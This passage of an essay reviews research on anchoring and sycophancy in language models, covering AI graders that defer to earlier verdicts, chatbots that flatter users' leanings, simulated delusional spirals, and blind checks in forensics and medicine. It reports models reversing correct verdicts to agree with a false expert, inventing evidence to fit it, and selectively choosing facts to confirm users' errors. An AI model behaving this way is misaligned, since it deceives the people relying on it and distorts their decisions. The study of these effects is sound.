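This may not be anchoring in the psychologists' sense. On one story, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without the note and about 4.36 with it, with almost no difference between a previous score of 1.0 and one of 3.9. A person anchored by a number moves further when the number is more extreme. GPT-4.1 seems instead to have reacted to an earlier grader having failed the story. On another text, however, its score did rise with the previous one. Every previous score was a failing one, so these results don't show whether a high score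 would have raised the new grade.

The dice throwers knew that their number was random, but nobody told the models that the earlier score was. The models' use of the score is therefore easier to justify, since a low mark from an earlier grader is normally a reason to look for faults. But the models also had the texts, and an independent grader would have given each text the same mark whatever the earlier score was.

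Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages that people had sorted into three categories according to whether they complied with a messaging campaign's rules. On 219 of them, the researchers showed the model a wrong label chosen at random. Without the label, the model chose that wrong category 11.4% of the time and the right one 76.3% of the time. With the label, it chose the wrong category 18.7% of the time. If the labels had been a user's decisions, agreement from the model that hadn't seen them would have had a likelihood ratio of about 6.7. For the model that had seen them, the ratio would have been at most 5.3, even if it had approved every correct label.

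An older model had misclassified the other 222 messages. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake on 66% of them when the older model's label was hidden and on 82% when it was shown. Hiding the label helped, but the two models' shared errors accounted for more of these mistakes than anchoring did.

Telling the model to disregard the earlier verdict had mixed results. On the compliance data, a warning removed the drop in overall accuracy, although the model still switched from the right answer to the suggested wrong one in 7 of 163 cases, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning. The same warning didn't help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. The average score fell by 0.46 with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the fall to 0.63. The scoring test used only one text, so it shows that these instructions can fail but not how often.

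### When the model can check for itself

A grader that only reads a text has little besides its own impression to weigh against an earlier verdict. Some newer graders can run programs, query databases and open files. In principle, a model that has seen the evidence itself should be less influenced by someone else's opinion.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models that judged whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing software or searching the web. Automatic checks established the right answer. Each model judged each case three times without a hint, then three times with a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict "with confidence". When the note was false, models reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task.

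In one case, a model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, but still failed the agent because the supposed expert had. In 67% of one Claude model's mistaken reversals and 75% of the other's, the model likewise investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it. The two open models, from Alibaba and OpenAI, more often stopped looking too early or made up evidence to support the expert's note. Another panel of models sorted the reversals into these groups, so the exact percentages are less certain than the reversals themselves.

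The Claude models changed their verdicts somewhat more often in cases they had investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling a model to look harder won't solve the problem. But the correlation is weak, at about 0.2, and may reflect difficulty more than effort, because hard cases probably need longer investigation and are also easier to get wrong. The reversals after a correct conclusion are better evidence for Brown and colleagues' view, since those models had already investigated enough to find the right answer.

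A note that asserted a fault influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more than one that asked it to check for the fault. Notes with "definitely" had more influence than notes with "might", and an expert's opinion had more than another model's. This fits the earlier evidence that models are more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions. But even a tentative remark, from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work, changed about a tenth of correct verdicts.

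The best of four remedies was to add a single line warning the model that any earlier review might be unreliable and telling it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. This cut Sonnet's mistaken reversals from 18% to 5%. It also reduced how often a true note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%, which Brown and colleagues count as a drawback. They would prefer a model that gives an earlier verdict the weight it deserves.

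Their argument is reasonable for a system that must issue the final verdict, but someone checking a decision has a different interest. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a blind model is right 85% of the time, and that the user's decision takes the place of the expert's note. With Sonnet's original rates, the model drops 30% of its mistaken objections and 18% of its justified ones, and its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 3.0. With the warning, the ratio rises to 4.5, compared with 5.67 for the blind model. The lost corrections matter less to this user than the objections that the warning preserves. But Brown and colleagues knew what kind of note the model would see when they wrote the warning, so users should expect a smaller improvement.

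### Models on appeal

Language models resist some influences that sway judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who designed the original, varied whether precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. His character had no bearing on the legal issue. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each version of the case 25 times. Their figures for the share of decisions upholding the conviction are below, along with those for 91 law students in a later experiment.

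| | Precedent for upholding, sympathetic defendant | Precedent for upholding, unsympathetic defendant | Precedent for reversal, sympathetic defendant | Precedent for reversal, unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% | 80% | 72% |
| Judges | 40% | 100% | 83% | 88% |
| Students | 91% | 92% | 60% | 61% |

The judges upheld the conviction less often when they had reason to like the defendant, and precedent did not move them in the expected direction. The individual percentages are rough because there were so few judges. GPT-4o responded to precedent and not to sympathy, much as the students did. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too, it still didn't favour the sympathetic defendant, but it stopped responding to precedent.

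An appeal is a second opinion on a decision somebody has already made, and GPT-4o's results in the table look worse when read that way. It upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when precedent favoured upholding it, and in 76% when precedent favoured reversal. If following precedent counts as the right answer, the model's agreement with the trial court has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, which would raise the probability that the court was right from 0.70 to 0.75. Its disagreement is far more informative, because it reversed 12 times out of 50 when precedent favoured reversal and once out of 50 when precedent favoured upholding.

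Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased towards upholding the lower court. The trial judgment may have anchored the model, or the model may have learned that most appeals fail. There may also have been legal reasons to uphold the judgment, since the precedent was persuasive and not binding. Everyone in the experiment reviewed a conviction, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o would have upheld acquittals as often.

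Posner and Saran removed most of this difficulty in a later experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). In a car accident case, a replacement judge had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which limited the damages, or Nebraska law, which did not. The judge received arguments from both sides, and the choice between the two laws was still open. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. The 61 federal judges who had taken the original test were right 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Only older models without a reasoning stage did worse than the judges, and only slightly.

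Sympathy for one of the parties did not affect GPT-5 or the judges this time, so the first experiment is weak evidence that sympathy generally sways judges. Some of the judges' departures from the expected answer may also have been defensible, because half of the versions used a flexible standard that gave them discretion to decide which state had the closest connection with the dispute.

These results are compatible with those of Brown and colleagues. Judges are legally required to ignore how sympathetic a defendant is, whereas an expert's verdict answers the same question the model has been asked. GPT-5 also received two opposing briefs and no earlier ruling on the point, which is close to a blind consultation and very unlike hearing one side and a conclusion from a user. Newer models are clearly better at applying the law. It is less clear that they are better at disregarding a verdict,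 because the two Claude models in the 2026 experiment were recent and capable and were still swayed by one.

### Risk scores as anchors for people

A machine's output can also anchor a person's judgment. Many American courts use risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another offence. One of the best known, COMPAS, gives a score up to 10.

In an online experiment, researchers showed people short profiles of 40 real defendants, each with a COMPAS risk score that had been lowered or raised by up to three points. People who saw the lowered scores rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, compared with 5.96 for those who saw the raised scores. This gap was about 57% of the difference between the scores the two groups saw. Some participants said they had used the score as a starting point, and others said they had used it to check their own view. They had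 reason to rely on COMPAS, since the genuine scores had been more accurate than people's unaided guesses (65% to 54%), but they had no way to tell that these scores had been altered.

In an earlier experiment with the same profiles, people who saw the genuine scores predicted reoffending no more accurately than people who saw none, which makes the scores' influence look less useful. A written caution about the tool made no significant difference either.

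The participants were online workers who had read a paragraph about each defendant. Judges know much more, and the effects found in real courts are correspondingly smaller. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, and concluded that the tools have had modest effects at most. In the first randomised trial in a court, with 1,891 cases, judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their decisions were no more or less accurate about who would reoffend than those of judges without the tool. Judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway, so the 70% overstates how often they deferred to the tool.

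Judges often overrode the tools. In Virginia, the recommendations seem to have influenced judges less over time, so judges don't appear to have grown more reliant on them. Overriding didn't always improve decisions. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm and appear to have used relevant facts that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others jailed people more often for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

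Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this research that judges rely too much on the tools. But the tools studied are mostly older statistical formulas that turn a handful of inputs into a score or category. A language model also gives reasons, and if anchoring works by bringing arguments to mind, the field trials of risk scores may underestimate such a model's influence.

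## What people do with the answer they get

A flattering answer does harm only if the reader believes it. People might discount a chatbot's praise as they would a salesman's, or ignore the praise and use the accompanying information. In the broadest experiment so far, people told a chatbot which way they were leaning before they made a decision. The chatbot mostly took their side, but on average they still moved away from their initial leaning.

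### A chatbot that took the user's side

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, drawn at random from a set of 30 that other economists had compiled. Some had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill, while others depended on preferences, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger. After reading about a decision, participants pressed one of two buttons to show which way they leaned, for example "send little or nothing" or "send a substantial amount".

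In about a third of cases, participants then decided without help. In the rest, they first chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The conversation opened with a prewritten, editable message that described the task and stated their leaning. The baseline chatbot had instructions meant to imitate an ordinary consumer product. A more sycophantic version had one extra line telling it to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning".

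The baseline chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet chatting with it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. If they had taken those arguments at face value, they should have moved further apart. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices on a task vary). The baseline chat narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but by enough to pass a lenient statistical test in only ten. In one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, it widened by enough to pass the same test.

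One participant was leaning towards taking on many counting jobs at 25 cents each. The baseline chatbot agreed that more jobs would mean more money, but warned that repetitive work feels longer than people expect and estimated how many minutes each job would take. The participant chose 10 of a possible 20 jobs. The more sycophantic chatbot told another participant, who was leaning towards fewer jobs, that the plan was sensible, and raised no objections. That participant chose four jobs.

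The table gives the effects of both chatbots compared with no chat, in standard deviations except for the first row.

| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between the two groups' confidence in opposite answers | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Error on tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
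| Certainty on tasks with a right answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty on other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Added sycophancy removed nearly all of the narrowing, but it didn't push participants' choices further apart than if they had never chatted. It did make people leaning in opposite directions surer that the right answer lay on their own side. The paper's discussion focuses mostly on choices, but the effect on confidence matters to anyone who consults a model for reassurance.

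Both chatbots made people surer of their decisions, and the more sycophantic one did so by a wider margin on tasks without a right answer. But once the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The baseline chatbot reduced them by 0.12, which is unlikely to be chance. People therefore can't infer from feeling surer that the consultation helped.

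### What the experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. Most (85%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming that it was, 82% expected it to drive the two groups apart, and only 10% expected them to converge at least as much as they did. The forecasts used a slightly different measure, which replaced choices with confidence ratings in three tasks with only two options. On that measure, the gap narrowed by 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.22.

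Most of the minority who expected convergence thought sycophancy would backfire because obvious flattery would make people reconsider. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the baseline chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy would pull them apart. As Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge, the survey may have exaggerated the experts' pessimism because it asked about sycophancy just before asking about its effects.

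### Why the choices converged

The most likely explanation is that people learned something. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more checkable facts. On tasks with a right answer, they also converged more when it mentioned a number close to that answer. Choices did not converge more in longer chats or in chats where the chatbot asked more questions, so extra time to think probably wasn't the cause. Of the three measures of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best and flattery predicted them worst. These are correlations within the experiment, not separate trials, but they are consistent with the improvement in accuracy.

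A chatbot that gives 62% of its arguments for the user's side and 38% against it is very different from one that only approves. An undecided person may not have thought of some of the objections it raises.

The result would matter less if the baseline chatbot were unusually frank, so the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline, and none was as sycophantic as the altered version. Sycophancy has shown no upward or downward trend since 2024. The comparison covers only each model's first reply, so it misses any tendency to give way as a conversation continues.

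### How settled is a leaning?

A leaning is only partly like a prior decision. Participants stated theirs before the chat, the chatbot had that information, and in 29 of the 30 tasks the leaning predicted what people chose when they had no help. But participants had formed it within a minute or so and recorded it by pressing a button that committed them to nothing. They had not picked an amount, told anyone, or acted. The ready-made messages also said they were only "leaning toward" an option, which invites advice in a way that "I've decided" does not.

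Padilla had reached a result before he opened ChatGPT, and the Swedish judges found the evidence stronger when they had ordered the detention themselves. Someone who has already decided may read the same reply differently from someone who is only leaning toward an answer, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not test anyone who had already decided. They also paid participants a small bonus for staying engaged and on topic. Someone who just wants a quick yes doesn't have that incentive to keep reading after getting it.

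### Being told that you were right

The human experiments in the *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues concerned conduct that participants had to defend, and the results were much less encouraging. In one, 804 participants read about a quarrel in which forum readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then imagined being the narrator and read an AI reply that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or sided with the forum. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 1.45 points less willing to make amends, for instance by apologising.

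Another 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight rounds. The researchers created sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of the model, and checked that the sycophantic one endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. The sycophantic version raised people's sense of being right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by half a point. It also mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may explain part of the effect, since it is easier to feel blameless when the conversation leaves out the other side.

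The published article adds a third experiment and covers 2,405 participants in total. The Decoder reports that the effect was the same when the reply had a neutral, machine-like tone and when participants were told that it came from an AI. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed the results either.

The two experiments described here had no group that went without AI, so they don't show that the sycophantic model made people more self-righteous than they would otherwise have been. Perhaps the frank model lowered people's opinion of their own conduct and the sycophantic one left it unchanged. Even then, someone looking for a second opinion would have done better with the frank model. Another limitation is that the experiments measured intentions, and people who say they will apologise don't always do it.

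### Guessing a rule

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths used a simple puzzle to measure confidence and correctness together. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. All three numbers had to be even, but most people's first guess is narrower, such as "numbers going up by two". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how likely they thought it was to be right, and the chatbot replied with another set of numbers that fitted the rule.

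The researchers varied how the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, chose those numbers.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

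With no special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. Someone who suspected "going up by two" would see 8, 10, 12, a correct example that doesn't test the guess. The chatbot could therefore leave people surer of a wrong answer without saying anything false. In another version, it was told to praise the participant's thinking but given no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Praise alone thus seems to have done less harm than poorly chosen evidence, which agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that flattery predicted choices least.

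Participants did best when they saw random examples, chosen without regard to their guess. They did better even than those who saw examples chosen to contradict it, although the paper doesn't report a test of that difference. Most people who saw random examples still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they at least knew they had failed. They also dropped out more often, with 16% never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming examples. If the people who left were the most confused, confidence may have fallen even further than the ratings show.

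The puzzle is artificial, and people have no pride at stake in it, unlike in their political opinions. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had people discuss highly polarised issues with chatbots. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models, without instructions to flatter, had no effect on attitudes. Together, the two summaries suggest that the harm came from more sycophancy than people would normally get from those models.

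### When the model doesn't know the user's view

In a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered problems that people usually get wrong (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). Some had no AI, while others had to send at least one message to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering. The chatbot was given the question but not the participant's view, unless the participant volunteered it.

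In one problem, the participant had already booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the local library offered a better room for free. Money that can't be recovered shouldn't affect the choice, but people without AI were 29 percentage points more likely to stick with the hotel if they had paid a non-refundable $300 than if they had paid a $30 deposit. The chatbot argued for the library regardless of how much had been spent, and the difference among people who had it was 16 points.

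In another problem, participants estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day, after judging whether the number was above or below a random figure. Raising that figure from 100 to 50,000 shifted the typical answer by about 24,000 without AI and by 2,000 with it. The true number is about 9,900. Participants with AI may have just adopted the chatbot's estimate, which is sensible if the estimate is good but replaces their judgement rather than improving it. On later problems without AI, those who had used the chatbot were no better at ignoring sunk costs than the other participants.

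The chatbot also worsened one bias, the decoy effect. When a magazine offered a print subscription at the same price as print and online together, the chatbot correctly identified the print-only offer as a decoy meant to make the bundle look good. It then recommended the bundle because the bundle was better than the decoy. A version that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers did not significantly reduce the effect of sunk costs.

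Many people found the exercise tiresome. In the group without AI, 94% of those who started finished, compared with 70% in the group that had to use the chatbot, and the people who left differed from those who stayed. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, these dropouts could shrink or even reverse some of the effects. The results are encouraging for models that don't know the user's view, but they aren't strong evidence.

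### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a more sycophantic adviser with a less sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots, but also included a group that decided alone. Their more sycophantic chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the baseline one, so without that group they might have reported that sycophancy polarises decisions. Both studies show that sycophancy pushes people towards their own side, but only Conlon and Schwardmann's shows that the rest of the advice can more than offset this.

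For someone who would otherwise ask nobody, the relevant comparison is with the group that decided alone. The frank adviser is the relevant comparison for someone who could ask a frank friend or put the question to the model differently.

The studies also measured different things. Choices about money or effort can stay the same while confidence changes, as happened when Conlon and Schwardmann added sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they felt, which is closer to confidence. The tasks differed too. A model can contribute facts to a tax estimate or a gamble, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account, so it may have little to offer beyond approval. Conlon and Schwardmann found less convergence on tasks with a moral or social side (0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 on the others), but that difference could be due to chance.

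There is only poor evidence that people who have already decided are easier to flatter. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy had about twice as large an effect on people imagining somebody else's quarrel as on people discussing their own. The experiments differed in other ways too, but people who know their own history may have firmer views, which would be harder to shift with either praise or criticism. None of these studies varied how firmly people had decided before the chat, so they can't settle the question.

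### A user who corrects for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result with a model in which people expect flattery and allow for it. The adviser has an honest estimate *s* and shifts it by an amount *β* towards the user's side. The user knows the usual shift, *β̄*, subtracts it, and averages what is left with their own view. If the adviser's estimate gets a weight of *w* in that average, and two users with opposite leanings start a distance *D* apart, advice changes the distance by

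*w* × (2(*β* − *β̄*) − *D*).

Only unexpected flattery pushes the users apart. When the adviser flatters exactly as much as expected, the first term is zero and the users move closer by *wD*, however large the flattery is.

In the experiment, *D* was 1.03 and the gap narrowed by 0.22, which gives a *w* of about 0.21. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which would require an unexpected shift of about 0.44 standard deviations towards each user's side. A shift of 0.51 would eliminate the convergence, and a larger one would move the users apart.

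The evidence that people make this correction is mixed. People who used AI at least weekly converged more with the baseline chatbot than people who used it less (0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10), as they should if experience teaches them to expect flattery. But the same formula implies an equally large difference with the more sycophantic chatbot, where both groups converged by 0.03. Frequent users may simply be better at getting useful information. Cheng and colleagues' participants don't seem to have corrected much, since they trusted the sycophantic model more and, as Batista and Griffiths note, rated it less biased.

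Users can also correct for flattery more easily in a number than in a verdict. If an adviser always adds $10,000 to a valuation, a user who knows this can subtract $10,000 to get the adviser's real estimate. A user who knows that a model leaves out 60% of its objections can trust its approval less, but can't tell which approvals replaced an objection. If the amount of flattery varies unpredictably, even the numerical correction is imperfect, and a rational user should give the advice less weight.

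### A user who spirals even when warned

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion from simulations. Its simulated user also reasons perfectly but talks to the chatbot for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot reports one of its two pieces of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, making it up if necessary. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

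This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened to half of the unsuspecting users whose chatbot was sycophantic in every round. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which true facts to report. In the simulation, each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of being misleading, so a chatbot with two pieces to choose from has at least one misleading piece 64% of the time. If the user keeps stating the false view, the chatbot can therefore support it with true facts in 64% of rounds, and a trusting user will grow surer of it.

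Chandra and colleagues then warned the user how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and the user tried to work out from the conversation how sycophantic this one was. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common with moderately sycophantic chatbots than with an impartial one. Extreme sycophancy was less dangerous because it was easy to spot. A chatbot that flattered by selecting true facts misled warned users more than one that invented facts, because its flattery was harder to detect.

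The warned user faces a small but real risk. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts undecided can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. Conlon and Schwardmann describe what happens on average, while Chandra and colleagues count rare disasters, so both can be right. Rare disasters still matter when a billion people use chatbots.

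The two accounts also differ in conversation length. Each fact in the simulation multiplies the user's odds by 1.5. A trusting user who keeps repeating a false view to a fully sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts would need about 36 rounds on average to go from 70% to 99% sure of it. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment sent only four or five messages per conversation. The risk of a spiral is small for someone who asks once about a decision and larger for someone who returns to the same question every evening for a month.

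Real people do not reason perfectly, so a warning may help them less than it helps the simulated user. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. They also cite interviews in which some users who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others didn't mind it.

### Why objections carry too little weight

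Besides hearing too much agreement, people respond too weakly to disagreement, as psychologists established long before chatbots. In a typical experiment, participants estimate a quantity, see an adviser's estimate and then revise their own. Someone who guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30% of the way. If the adviser is as accurate as the participants, they should on average move halfway. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, found that people moved roughly 20% to 30% of the way. The weight of 0.21 implied by Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is at the low end of that range, although their chatbot seldom gave people a single figure to move towards.

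People tend to give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called egocentric discounting. They proposed that this happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. A language model does give reasons, which ought to help. But someone who has already decided has had time to collect reasons of their own, and has to weigh an objection against all of them. In later experiments, Yaniv also found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. This is partly sensible, because a very different estimate is more likely to be a mistake, but it also means that people tend to discount advice most when they are badly wrong.

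In the earlier worked example, a user is 70% likely to be right. When a model with 85% blind accuracy objects, that probability should fall to 29%, and the user should reconsider. If the user gives the objection only a third of its proper weight, by taking the cube root of its likelihood ratio, the probability falls only to about 57%, and the decision stands. If the same user also takes a sycophantic model's approval at face value, the consultation can hardly ever change the decision, because approval makes the user more confident and an objection doesn't lower their confidence enough to change their choice.

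## Deciding first and keeping the decision out of the question

A model's answer may anchor someone who asks before deciding, leaving them without a separate opinion for the model to check. If they decide first and tell the model what they decided, their decision may anchor its answer.

Blind consultation avoids both problems. The user decides, writes down the decision and the reasons for it, and asks the model without revealing either. The user then compares the two answers. The Constitutional Court found that Padilla had decided first, but the wording of his questions gave his decision away.

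### A trial of who goes first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference works, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and could revise those answers. Graders marked the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps without knowing where each answer came from.

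| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with reference works only | 75% |
| Doctors first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the doctors | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders may be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But the model-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, a difference less likely to be due to chance. The 75% comes from the initial answers of the doctors who decided first, so part of their improvement may come from looking at each case twice. After they consulted the model, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

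Neither order was blind. The doctors who decided first gave the model their answers along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but this didn't keep it independent. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had been given them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Many of the repeated diagnoses may have been sensible, but a doctor could easily have taken the repetition for confirmation. Of the doctors who decided first, 97% said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

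The trial therefore compares doctors with a model when both may be anchored. It doesn't show how doctors would have done if they had decided first and then pasted only the case into the model. At least one of the six who broke the rules did this, but six are too few to compare with the rest.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how such exposure affects the model's accuracy. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the case again with a doctor's reasoning and had to do its own analysis.

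When the doctor's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but there was no drop for Gemini 3 Pro when it reasoned at length. When the doctor's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though some of that gain must come from copying the list. Lopez and colleagues advise doctors who use easily swayed models to get the model's own list before entering their reasoning. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis can still do this, as long as they haven't told the model what it is.

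### Fields that hide the first verdict

Forensic laboratories have used blind checks for longer. A firearms examiner compares marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them, and a second examiner may then verify the conclusion. In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first concluded.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study of real firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner was blind. The difference was greater when the first examiner had the higher professional status. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that blind examiners at a Houston laboratory initially disagreed with their colleagues in 8 of 40 firearms cases (20%). If the European result applied there, examiners who knew the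 first conclusion would have disagreed in only about 5% of cases, a yielding rate of roughly three-quarters. Nobody knows the true answer in most real cases, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the lost objections were correct.

The critique of forensic evidence calls verification that isn't blind "worse than ineffective", because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. This is too strong as a general rule, since a verifier who often defers to the first conclusion still catches some errors. The harm comes from treating the verifier's agreement as independent.

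*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates how many errors a blind second check would catch. Examiners in the study wrongly ruled out 8.8% of matching pairs of prints. The researchers estimated that an independent second examination would contradict 81% of those errors and repeat the other 19%. If the examiners' errors were unrelated, the second examiner would repeat only about 9%, so even an examiner who doesn't know the first decision shares some of the first examiner's mistakes.

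When the same examiners saw the prints again months later, they avoided 70% of their earlier errors of this kind. Someone without a second adviser might therefore gain a good deal by setting a decision aside and reconsidering it later. Asking the same model again doesn't have the same benefit, because its answers tend to repeat the same errors.

The cost of blind checking depends on the type of work. The Houston laboratory's wider programme, which also included test samples disguised as ordinary cases, spent heavily on supplies at first. After that, preparing the samples cost little compared with conventional tests, except in toxicology. Blind verification also takes a second examiner's time. When the two Houston examiners disagreed, they discussed their reasons until they agreed on a conclusion, and a third examiner was available if they couldn't. They never needed the third, but discussion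 may have let the more senior examiner prevail.

A forensic examiner sometimes needs information that could bias the analysis, such as a suspect's fingerprint. *Biased and Biasing* describes linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the crime scene evidence before seeing anything about the suspect. The FBI emphasised this order more after it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official inquiry had criticised the examiners for circular reasoning because Mayfield's print influenced what they saw in the print from the scene.

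*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A pathologist, for example, examines the body before reading about the circumstances of the death. By the same reasoning, a user should share their decision last, because it may bias the model and can't replace the facts behind it.

Radiology uses a similar safeguard. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and some hide the first reader's opinion from the second. Everett and colleagues cite research in which radiologists anchored on an AI's reading when they saw it first, which is a reason for radiologists to record their own opinion before looking at the AI's.

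### A founder chooses a supplier

Suppose the founder of a bicycle light company can buy battery packs from two suppliers. One is cheaper, and the other has had fewer defects. She has chosen the cheaper one and wants to check her choice.

Before opening a chatbot, she writes down her choice, how sure she is and why. She is 70% sure, and her reasons are that the cheaper packs would save 9% and that the supplier's sales manager answers quickly. She also writes down what would change her mind, such as a defect rate above 2%. Without the note, she might later believe that she had always had doubts, or that she had thought of a reason the model gave her.

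Before reading the model's answer, she also chooses her criteria (total cost over two years, defect rate and reliable delivery) and decides roughly how much each matters. Otherwise, she could read the answer and then favour whichever criterion supports her choice. The criteria may already reflect her decision, so she could ask a model what a company should consider when buying battery packs, in a separate conversation that mentions neither offer. This is a common-sense precaution more than an established finding.

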